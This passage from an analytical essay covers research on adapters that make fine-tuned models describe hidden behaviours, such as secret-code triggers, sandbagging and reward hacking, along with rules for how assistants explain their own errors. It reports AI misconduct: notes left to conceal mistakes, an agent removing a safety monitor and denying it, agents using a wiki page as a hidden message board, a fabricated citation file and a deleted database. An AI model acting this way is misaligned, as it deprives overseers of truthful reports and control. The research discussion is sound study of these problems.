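Other researchers have trained models to describe the change itself. In the notation of Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, θ₀ stands for the weights of a base model and θ₀ + τᵢ for its weights after a particular fine-tune, so τᵢ is what that fine-tune changed. The method uses an adapter, whose added weights we can call φ:

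1. The researchers make many fine-tuned variants of the base model, each with a known behavior, and write a description yᵢ of each one.
2. They train a single adapter across all the variants. When they ask a general question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?", the model with weights θ₀ + τᵢ + φ learns to answer yᵢ. Only φ changes during this training.
3. They add the finished adapter to a variant that was not part of the training, and ask the question again.

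The training minimizes the average, over all the variants, of

−log P(yᵢ | q, θ₀ + τᵢ + φ).

Because q, θ₀ and φ are the same for every variant, only τᵢ, the weight change from fine-tuning, can determine which answer is right. Different fine-tunes produce different weights, and the model can learn from those differences. Confession training lacks this advantage when the cause of the misbehavior is hidden.

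In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 variants that each kept bringing up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100, scoring each description from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the true topic. With Qwen3 4B, the average score was 4.76. The variants' descriptions without the adapter averaged 1.21, and another model's guesses from their answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The adapter worked almost as well on variants that responded to an invisible character instead of a code, although it had not been trained on any variants of that kind.

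Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover a headline from a model variant that had learned 100 news stories about the same event. Each adapter scored above 4 on its own task but was nearly useless on the other's, scoring about 1.2.

They also trained an adapter to name the secret codes instead of the topics, and it failed on all 100 test variants for each of the five models they tried. They suggest naming the codes may be harder because the model has to work backward from something it has only learned to recognize. Shenoy and colleagues had a similar result with nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. Their adapter revealed the harmful compliance at least once for seven of the nine models, but never mentioned the cipher. An investigator would want to know the trigger, because it determines which users see the misbehavior.

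### Reports of behavior that isn't there

Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapters on a wider range of behaviors, using hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B. One variant downplayed fire risks, and another introduced errors only when asked to correct spelling. The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors and not to confess them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses per model was correct, so a single guess would have been right less often.

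Another model had learned 52 habits that exploited biases in the software that scored its answers during training. It admitted to only 2 of them without the adapter. With the adapter it admitted to 16, but it never reported the aim behind all 52, which was to earn high scores. An adapter for GPT-4o in April 2025 might similarly have described the flattery, which users had already noticed, without tracing it to the changes OpenAI had made in how it scored answers.

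False reports are a more serious problem. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models that had none of the behaviors in its training set, the models tended to claim one of them anyway. To reduce this, the researchers added a second stage of training:

1. They kept 10% of the variants out of the first stage.
2. They had these variants describe themselves with the adapter on, and a judge model scored each description for accuracy from 1 to 10.
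3. They paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with descriptions that scored at least two points lower. They also paired correct descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors.
4. They trained the adapter to make the better description in each pair more likely, a method called direct preference optimization.

This increased the share of accurate descriptions, but false reports remained common, especially when the researchers applied the adapter to the base model itself, where τ is zero. This is a problem for incident investigations because τ is also zero when the cause is a prompt edit or a server fault. An investigator who used the adapter on such an incident could easily get a specific, confident account of a fine-tune that never happened.

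One comparison gives a rough idea of how little a single report is worth. The researchers applied an adapter to two models that deliberately did badly on tests, and 33.0% of the answers claimed behavior of this kind. So did 15.8% of the answers from models with other hidden behaviors. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is doing badly on purpose. By Bayes' theorem, one such claim raises it to

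0.10 × 0.330 / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158),

or about 19%.

The results also vary unpredictably between behaviors. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the Introspection Adapters method on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3 14B, asking 100 general questions five times each. One model added French phrases to its responses when the prompt contained some French, and at least one of its five answers to each question described this behavior. Another model switched entirely to French after a secret marker. None of its answers described this, and at least 99% confidently described some other behavior.

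Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model they examine, using the data from that model's fine-tuning. They record the model's activations on the fine-tuning examples and on neutral ones, and calculate

v = average activation on fine-tuning examples − average activation on neutral examples.

They then train the adapter so that the model's activations stay close to v while it answers general questions about itself in ordinary English. Across the eight fine-tunes, this produced a correct report for 66% of the questions, compared with 39% for Introspection Adapters. False claims of unusual behavior fell from 59% of answers to 29%. That is a large improvement, but many of the reports are still wrong, and an investigator would not know which ones.

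A more direct solution is to train on cases where the model learned nothing. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) included weight updates of zero and of random noise in the training data, and trained their model to answer that it had learned nothing new. It quickly learned to do so. But when they gave it real updates that were not in its training data, it produced a correct description for only 2% of the new facts and 16% of the new behaviors, even with 100 attempts per update.

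### Side effects that nobody intended

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a behavior and trained a model to show it. Problems in real fine-tuning are often unintended. For example, a shop might fine-tune its assistant on old emails to improve its writing style, and the assistant might also learn the old refund rule from them.

Yoshida and colleagues studied the side effects of fine-tuning in 213 models from Hugging Face. They gave each model and its base version 1,523 prompts from safety tests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and scored how far the answers complied with harmful requests. Then they trained adapters to report whether fine-tuning had made a model safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The table shows the adapters' accuracy on fine-tuned models that were not in the training data.

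| Method | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| Asking the fine-tuned model without an adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| A probe that reads the model's activations | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| A standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| An adapter that processes the fine-tune's effect separately | 72.6% | 60.6% |

The best adapter beat always giving the most common answer by about seven or eight percentage points. When the safety category was also new, its lead was eight points on Qwen3 and one point on Gemma 3. These gains are modest, and a developer can get a better answer by running the safety tests, which Yoshida and colleagues used to establish the correct answers. They propose the adapters as a low-compute first check before a full evaluation.

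Kutsyk and Zieliński also looked at unintended effects. They fine-tuned a model only on false answers to trivia questions, such as that Paris is the capital of Latvia, and it began to give false answers more widely. According to a judge model, 420 of the fine-tuned model's 500 self-reports described this broader tendency, such as "I tend to say things that are not true." But across the experiments of this type, independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports the judge had classed as broad.

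Another of their tests gives better evidence that such reports depend on what a model has learned. They saved copies of the French-switching model at five points during its fine-tuning and trained an adapter for each. The model reported the behavior for at most 8% of questions when it had barely learned to switch languages, and for more than 50% once it had mostly learned to. If the adapters had only been repeating the fine-tuning data, the early copies should have reported the behavior too.

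### Checking a report from the inside

A model's accurate description of itself can still be a confabulation, if the model would have given it even if it were false. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore distinguishes two properties of a report. It is faithful if it matches how the model behaves, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes.

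They repeated the experiment with invented characters on Qwen3 32B, this time measuring the model at different points in its fine-tuning. At an early checkpoint, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Bigger models seem to have an advantage in reporting. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

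To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but one was built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful reporters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

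They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect. This supports the idea that their choices and reports had a common source inside the model.

The method can't yet certify an individual model, because the scores of faithful and unfaithful adapters overlap. All the faithful adapters were built on the late checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on the early checkpoint, so some of the difference in scores may come from the checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", like a shop assistant that blames an outdated page and happens to be right.

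### Self-report or measuring instrument

A model with one of these adapters may be reporting on itself, or the adapter may be a tool that other people use to measure the model. Shenoy and colleagues lean toward the first view because very small adapters work surprisingly well. On Qwen3 14B, a minimal adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. They conclude that the model already contains the information and needs only a little help to report it. But they don't claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense of privileged access.

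The probe results in Yoshida's experiment support the opposite conclusion. A probe's output is not a self-report, yet the probe scored almost as well as the adapters on new models. On familiar models with new safety categories, its average score was higher than either adapter's.

The Imprint Reader makes it even harder to distinguish a model that reports on itself from a separate instrument that reads it. Chen and colleagues start with a copy of the base model and train the whole copy to read other models' updates. This training changes the weights by ρ, so the Reader has weights θ₀ + ρ. To read an update τ, they temporarily add it to the Reader, which gives θ₀ + ρ + τ. This has the same form as the adapted model, θ₀ + τ + φ. The main difference is how much the researchers added, even though the Reader looks like a separate instrument and the adapted model looks like a self-reporter.

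For an incident investigation, it is safer to treat both as instruments for measuring the model than as the model's own testimony, and to find out how often they are wrong. The assistant that customers talk to would normally run without the adapter, so if a customer asked it what a fine-tune had changed, it could only pass on what somebody else had measured.

### Using such a tool after an incident

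Even if an adapter correctly reports that the shop's model tends to quote 90 days for returns, that doesn't show that the fine-tune caused Tuesday's errors. To find out, the developer has to rerun Tuesday's conversation with weights θ₀ + τ and with weights θ₀, and compare how often each version quotes 90 days. The adapter's description helps the developer decide which tests to run first. The adapter may be more reliable when the developer already suspects a specific behavior. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter to also answer yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a specific behavior, and it was over 90% accurate.

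The investigator also has to choose the right starting point for the comparison. If the shop fine-tuned its model in March and the errors began on a Tuesday in June, the relevant τ is the difference between Monday's weights and Tuesday's, which may be zero. An adapter trained on the original base model would still accurately describe the March fine-tune, and the shop might mistake that change for the cause of the June errors. Adapters are also less likely to describe tendencies that were already in the base model. In two tests, Shenoy's adapters described a behavior in 22% and 26% of answers when a later fine-tune had added it, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model had it from the start.

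A developer can find out whether τ is zero without an adapter, by comparing the two sets of weights. xAI could have checked Grok's story about a "May 2025 fine-tuning update" this way. If the weights are identical, the cause is in the prompt, the retrieved text or the software, and reading the weights won't reveal it. In its accounts of six faults and changes in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic doesn't attribute any of them to a change in Claude's weights, so an adapter would have had nothing to find in those cases.

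These tools require access to the model's weights, and the methods that train a shared adapter also require hundreds or thousands of variants of the same base model. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method requires the fine-tuning data instead of the variants. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so outsiders with enough computing power can examine fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B. For ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, the developer would have to run the tool or give an outside evaluator such as METR access to the weights.

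A developer that ran such a tool on its own model after an incident would also decide which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Outsiders could judge the result only if the developer disclosed how often the tool reports a change in an unchanged model.

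## What an assistant should say: the arguments and five possible rules

Engineers with logs, reruns and adapters may need weeks to find a cause, but an assistant has to reply within seconds when a customer asks why it got something wrong. Its developer therefore has to decide in advance what kind of answer it should give.

### The argument for restraint

Someone who thinks assistants should not explain their own misbehavior could argue as follows:

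1. Nobody should assert that a factor caused an incident without evidence that favors it over rival causes.
2. When the cause is hidden, the assistant has no such evidence.
3. People give weight to what the assistant tells them, and some will act on it.
4. So when the cause is hidden, the assistant should not assert one.

The demand for evidence is reasonable for claims about a particular event, but it doesn't rule out mentioning common causes. It may seem too strict, because people often name causes from experience alone. A mechanic who hears that a car won't start may blame the battery before opening the hood. But people expect more from a flat statement about a particular case. If a woman holds one of a million lottery tickets, a friend who hasn't seen the draw can tell her the odds, but he shouldn't tell her "Your ticket lost", even though it almost certainly did. Similarly, the mechanic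 can say that it's usually the battery, and the clothing shop's assistant can say that outdated pages often cause errors like Tuesday's. The assistant would need evidence about Tuesday's error itself to say "I relied on an outdated version of our policy".

By definition, an assistant lacks evidence about a hidden cause, but not every cause is hidden. Sometimes the context contains evidence, as when Grok could read its instruction about Musk and Trump. The outdated page is also evidence if it is still in the shop assistant's context, but a typo alone might have produced the error. The assistant would then be safer saying "The page I retrieved gives 90 days" than "The page caused my mistake."

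People have believed assistants' statements about their own misbehavior. News outlets ran headlines based on an apology that a user had told Grok to write, and some reporters repeated the Replit agent's claim that nobody could recover the deleted data. Perhaps the public will learn to ignore such statements. That would reduce the harm from false explanations, but it is hardly a reason to offer explanations, since true ones would then do no good.

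The best reply to the argument accepts every step and points out that it only forbids *asserting* a cause. An assistant can still offer a guess, as long as it labels it as one. Suppose a guess is right with probability p. Repairing the right thing is worth b to the shop, and repairing the wrong thing costs c. If the shop acts on the guess immediately, it gains on average

pb − (1 − p)c.

If the shop can first run a test that costs t and settles whether the guess is right, it makes the repair only when the repair will help. It then gains

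pb − t,

which is better whenever t is less than (1 − p)c.

For example, suppose rebuilding the document index saves the shop $500 if an outdated page is causing the errors and wastes $200 if it isn't. If the guess has a 10% chance of being right, rebuilding immediately loses $130 on average. If the shop first spends $10 on a test and rebuilds only if the test confirms the guess, it gains $40 on average. A guess that is probably wrong can be worth having if it comes with a cheap test. When the assistant presents the guess as a fact, the shop has less reason to run the test.

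### The argument for explaining

The most practical argument on the other side is that people need a diagnosis to repair the damage. But when an agent deletes a database, the owner's most urgent questions are which command it ran, which database it deleted and whether a backup exists. The agent can often answer these from its session without knowing why it ran the command. The owner does need the cause to prevent a repeat, but she may not be able to wait weeks for an investigation, and a small incident may never get one. A list of possible causes to check is useful to her even if the agent can't say which one is responsible.

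A second argument is that refusing to explain can look like concealment, and models have tried to conceal things. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, introduced a scheme for disclosing cases where its models pursue unintended aims, along with six reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which left notes for itself during training to "conceal mistakes or misaligned behavior". One note read "Be transparent only if asked." *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

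If assistants always reply "I can't discuss that", users can't distinguish a cautious assistant from one that is hiding something. A specific refusal, such as "I can't see the instructions I had on Tuesday", is better because the customer learns what is missing and the shop can check whether the claim is true.

An assistant may also reveal something its maker would rather not mention. OpenAI's reporting scheme is voluntary, so the company can leave cases out. Forlini notes that researchers and journalists had reported some incidents before OpenAI did, including one in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki page as a message board. An assistant that quotes its own instructions, as Grok did in February 2025, gives the public another source of information. But a developer can let an assistant quote its instructions without letting it name causes it has no evidence for.

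### Giving reasons as a commitment

Both arguments treat an explanation as a description of the past. Some philosophers think that giving a reason is also partly a commitment about future conduct. In *Is "Self-Knowledge" an Empirical Problem?* (1996), Victoria McGeer argues that people's authority about their own minds comes less from observing themselves well than from being able to act in line with what they say. If a man tells his friends that he disapproves of gambling, they expect him to stay out of casinos, and he can help make the statement true by doing so.

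Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin apply a similar idea to confabulation in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015). They argue that stating a reason helps to regulate what the speaker does next. It therefore matters whether the speaker lives up to the reason, as well as whether it misdescribes what was in the speaker's mind, which is the usual complaint about confabulated reasons. A shopper who wrongly believes that she chose a pair of stockings for its knitting may start paying attention to knitting and let it guide her next choice.

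On this view, "I should have checked the current policy" might be worth saying even if failing to check didn't cause Tuesday's error, as long as the assistant now starts checking. This could work within a single conversation, because the sentence stays in the context and can influence later answers. A developer could measure its effect by running the same conversation with and without it.

The effect may not last, since even explicit reminders worked less well after three turns in Anthropic's reruns. The sentence can also drop out of the model's context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, says that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. A customer could therefore still see a promise on the screen that the model can no longer read.

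An assistant without lasting memory can't carry the commitment into other conversations. A memory feature would help, and a model can try to use one to influence its later work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it left notes for itself. But those notes were instructions to hide mistakes, so memory can preserve a bad commitment as easily as a good one. Whoever runs the product can also erase the memory.

The shop is in a much better position to make promises than the assistant, because it can test every prompt change before customers see it, and customers can hold it to a promise to do so. The assistant should make only commitments small enough to keep, such as "For the rest of this conversation, I'll quote return periods from the shop's policy page." It can say this without making any claim about what went wrong on Tuesday. A false explanation may lead the shop's engineers to look for the fault in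 the wrong place, even if the assistant behaves well afterward.

### Five rules applied to the refund incident

Suppose again that the typo and the outdated page were both in place on Tuesday, that the typo caused most of the errors, and that the shop has since corrected both. On Wednesday, the assistant can see Tuesday's conversation and its current instructions. The table gives a possible answer under each of five rules. The assistant can give the answer that relays a finding only after the shop completes its report on Thursday and adds it to the context.

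| Rule | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Decline | "I can't discuss earlier answers. Please contact the shop." |
| Report the record only | "On Tuesday I told you that you had 90 days. My current instructions give 30. I can't see what they said on Tuesday." |
| Report the record and offer labeled hypotheses with a test | The same, plus: "Two untested possibilities are a mistake in my instructions and an outdated policy page. It could also be something else. The shop can check both in Tuesday's records and rerun my answer with each one corrected." |
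| Relay a named official finding | "The shop's Thursday report found that a typing error in my instructions caused most of the wrong answers. I haven't seen the tests behind it." |
| Explain freely | "I relied on an outdated version of our policy. I should have checked the current one." |

Declining avoids false explanations, but it doesn't help the customer, and it protects the shop, which has already refused her return. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A customer without one may need the assistant to confirm that it quoted 90 days. In a new session, where the assistant has no evidence about Tuesday, "I have no record of that conversation" would still be more informative than a general refusal.

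The customer can show the shop this accurate record when she asks it to honor the 90 days. The record is much less useful to an engineer. It can also mislead, because without the sentence about not seeing Tuesday's instructions, a reader would naturally infer that the assistant had been told 30 days and had ignored it. If the shop supplies Tuesday's prompt, the assistant can also say whether its answer followed that prompt, as OpenAI trains models to do in a confession.

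The record also has to be genuine. In another of OpenAI's six reports, a model had solved a problem with Python, but its instructions required it to cite a web source, so it uploaded a file to cite. If a shop requires its assistant to cite a log entry, the shop's software should attach the entry or confirm that it existed before the customer asked.

Labeled hypotheses are the most useful addition for an engineer, but a developer needs a way to exclude empty ones. The developer could sensibly require each hypothesis to come with a test whose result would be different if the hypothesis were false. The Replit agent's claim that it panicked would not meet this requirement, but its claim that an empty query result led it to run the next command would. An engineer could restore the database, change the query result and see whether the agent still ran the command.

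Even so, listing two possible causes can distract people from a third. During Claude's decline in August 2025, an assistant listing common causes might well have left out misrouted requests or a compiler bug. A company could also instruct its assistant to list only causes that don't embarrass it, such as a customer misreading the page. Adding "It could also be something else" makes people a little less likely to overlook other causes, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing which ones are listed.

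The sample that relays the shop's report is the only one that correctly names the main cause. But the rule carries a serious risk of shielding the company, which may publish a self-serving account or none at all. An assistant that could cite only official findings would have had nothing to relay about the German wiki page while outsiders were already reporting on it. Letting it cite outside investigators too would help, provided they had examined evidence. Otherwise the assistant might relay news stories that quoted its own earlier guesses.

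The free explanation is wrong about the main cause in this case, though it is the most satisfying to read. It could lead the shop to rebuild an index that is already fixed and leave its process for editing prompts unchanged. Saying "I should have checked" also shifts blame from the shop to software that can't refund anyone. Under the rule that allows labeled hypotheses, the assistant can still give most of the clues that a developer might worry about losing to strict rules, because most are either facts in the context or ideas that somebody could test.

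### Public accounts and private debugging

A developer can combine these rules. The assistant could always report the record and add a named finding when there is one. Whether it should also add hypotheses depends a good deal on who is asking.

An engineer in a private debugging session can open the logs, rerun the model and discard a bad guess in minutes, so even unlikely hypotheses are worth hearing. Most readers of a public post can't test a guess, and a wrong one may reach thousands of them. It may also end up in the assistant's own search results, as the "MechaHitler" meme did. The assistant therefore needs a stricter rule in public, where it should report the record and any findings with a named source but not speculate about causes.

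The stricter rule should still let a public account quote its instructions. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a prompt confidential, such as unreleased products or security details. In that case, the assistant can say that it has instructions it can't share, which is much less misleading than denying they exist.

A private conversation may become public. The Replit agent was talking to a single customer when it claimed to have panicked, and his screenshots reached the international press. Developers should therefore train assistants to label a guess in the same sentence that states it, as in "one untested possibility is an outdated page". If the assistant gives a confident paragraph with a disclaimer at the end, a reporter can easily quote the paragraph and leave out the disclaimer.

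The shop's customer falls between these two groups. Her conversation is private, but she can't inspect the retrieval log to test the assistant's hypotheses, so they are of little use to her. Whether the listener can test a guess matters more here than whether the conversation is public, so the assistant could give her the record and send its hypotheses to the shop's engineers.

### What OpenAI's rules imply

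Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but applying them to the question "why did you do that?" takes some inference. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organized it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. This most naturally implies that a model should report its conduct accurately and shouldn't present a guess about a hidden cause as knowledge, which seems to allow labeled hypotheses but not free explanation.

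The revised Spec also gives models some responsibility for volunteering information. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should make its actions legible and flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. This is close to the opposite of "Be transparent only if asked," and implies that an agent that deletes a database should report the deletion before the owner discovers it.

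Another change may weaken the record. Mowshowitz notes that the section on controlling and communicating side effects has moved from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level. A user could presumably tell an agent to skip such reports and then not have them after an accident. A company that wants to investigate incidents should keep its own logs rather than depend on the agent's messages.

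The Spec's list of risks has changed too. The 2025 version distinguished misaligned goals, where the model pursues the wrong objective, from execution errors, where it understands the task but carries it out badly. The new version combines these into one category, failures that originate with GPT, and also lists manipulation by third parties and harmful instructions from users or developers. Mowshowitz would have kept the distinction, and investigators need it. But the broader category may be safer for an assistant's own statements, because an assistant often can't tell whether it had the wrong goal or made an execution error. The shop's typo is hard to classify under either version because it was a harmful instruction that nobody meant to give.

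In the 2025 version, OpenAI also committed to being transparent with people about the "important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". This is one of the red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged. The "reasons" are probably OpenAI's reasons for its rules, which it publishes mainly through the Spec, and not a model's diagnosis of a particular mistake. The commitment covers ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require businesses that build on its models to follow it, so the clothing shop could keep its prompt history private.

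The revised Spec lets users explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user would like to hear it. So a model shouldn't confess just because an angry customer accuses it of something. An explicit request for a "heartfelt apology" is a harder case, because people who later see the apology may not see the request. A developer could have the model label any statement about its own conduct that takes a perspective the user requested.

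OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Judgment may not be enough when a model explains its own misbehavior, because a model that is confabulating often can't tell that its explanation has no basis. An explicit rule to check the context for evidence would be more dependable. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and the agent that denied removing a safety monitor is an example.

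### What Anthropic's and xAI's rules imply

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In a new version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about "what you did and didn't do", its confidence in its conclusions, and its mistakes, and to express no more or less confidence than the evidence supports. Together these requirements favor reporting the record and labeling hypotheses, although that is an inference.

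The constitution lets businesses restrict what Claude discusses, but it doesn't let them direct Claude to deceive users in ways that damage the users' interests. If the shop told Claude to blame "a temporary AI malfunction" while Tuesday's faulty prompt was in its context, Claude could presumably decline to discuss the cause, but it shouldn't repeat the false explanation.

Anthropic also wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes, as a mature adult would. This fits McGeer's view of reasons as commitments, and it's an attractive trait in a colleague, but it could also encourage Claude to accept blame for an employee's typo. Claude should therefore take ownership only after the record has established that the mistake was its own. In the constitution, Anthropic says it doesn't treat Claude's statements about being conscious as evidence that it is, because Claude's training data could have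 produced them whether or not it is conscious. The same reasoning applies when Claude gives a plausible explanation of an incident.

xAI took a different approach in July 2025, after Grok's search for its own surname led it to the "MechaHitler" meme. It added a rule to Grok 4's prompt for questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences. In such cases, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and Grok should rely on its own knowledge and avoid searching, even if the user asks it to.

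This is a reasonable way to stop Grok from adopting a name or an opinion that strangers have attributed to it. The rule works badly for incidents, because Grok's own knowledge normally doesn't include a prompt edit or server fault from after its training. Applied literally, the rule would keep Grok from finding an independent investigation, and the ban on searching could keep it from finding xAI's own statement. The rule might also encourage false denials, such as Grok's August 2025 claim that screenshots of its suspended account were fabricated, although nobody has shown that the rule caused that answer.

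xAI could fix much of this by treating the two kinds of question separately. Grok doesn't need a web search to say what it thinks about a political issue. To say why its account was suspended, it needs a dated finding from someone who has seen the platform's records, and if it can't find one, it should say that it doesn't know.
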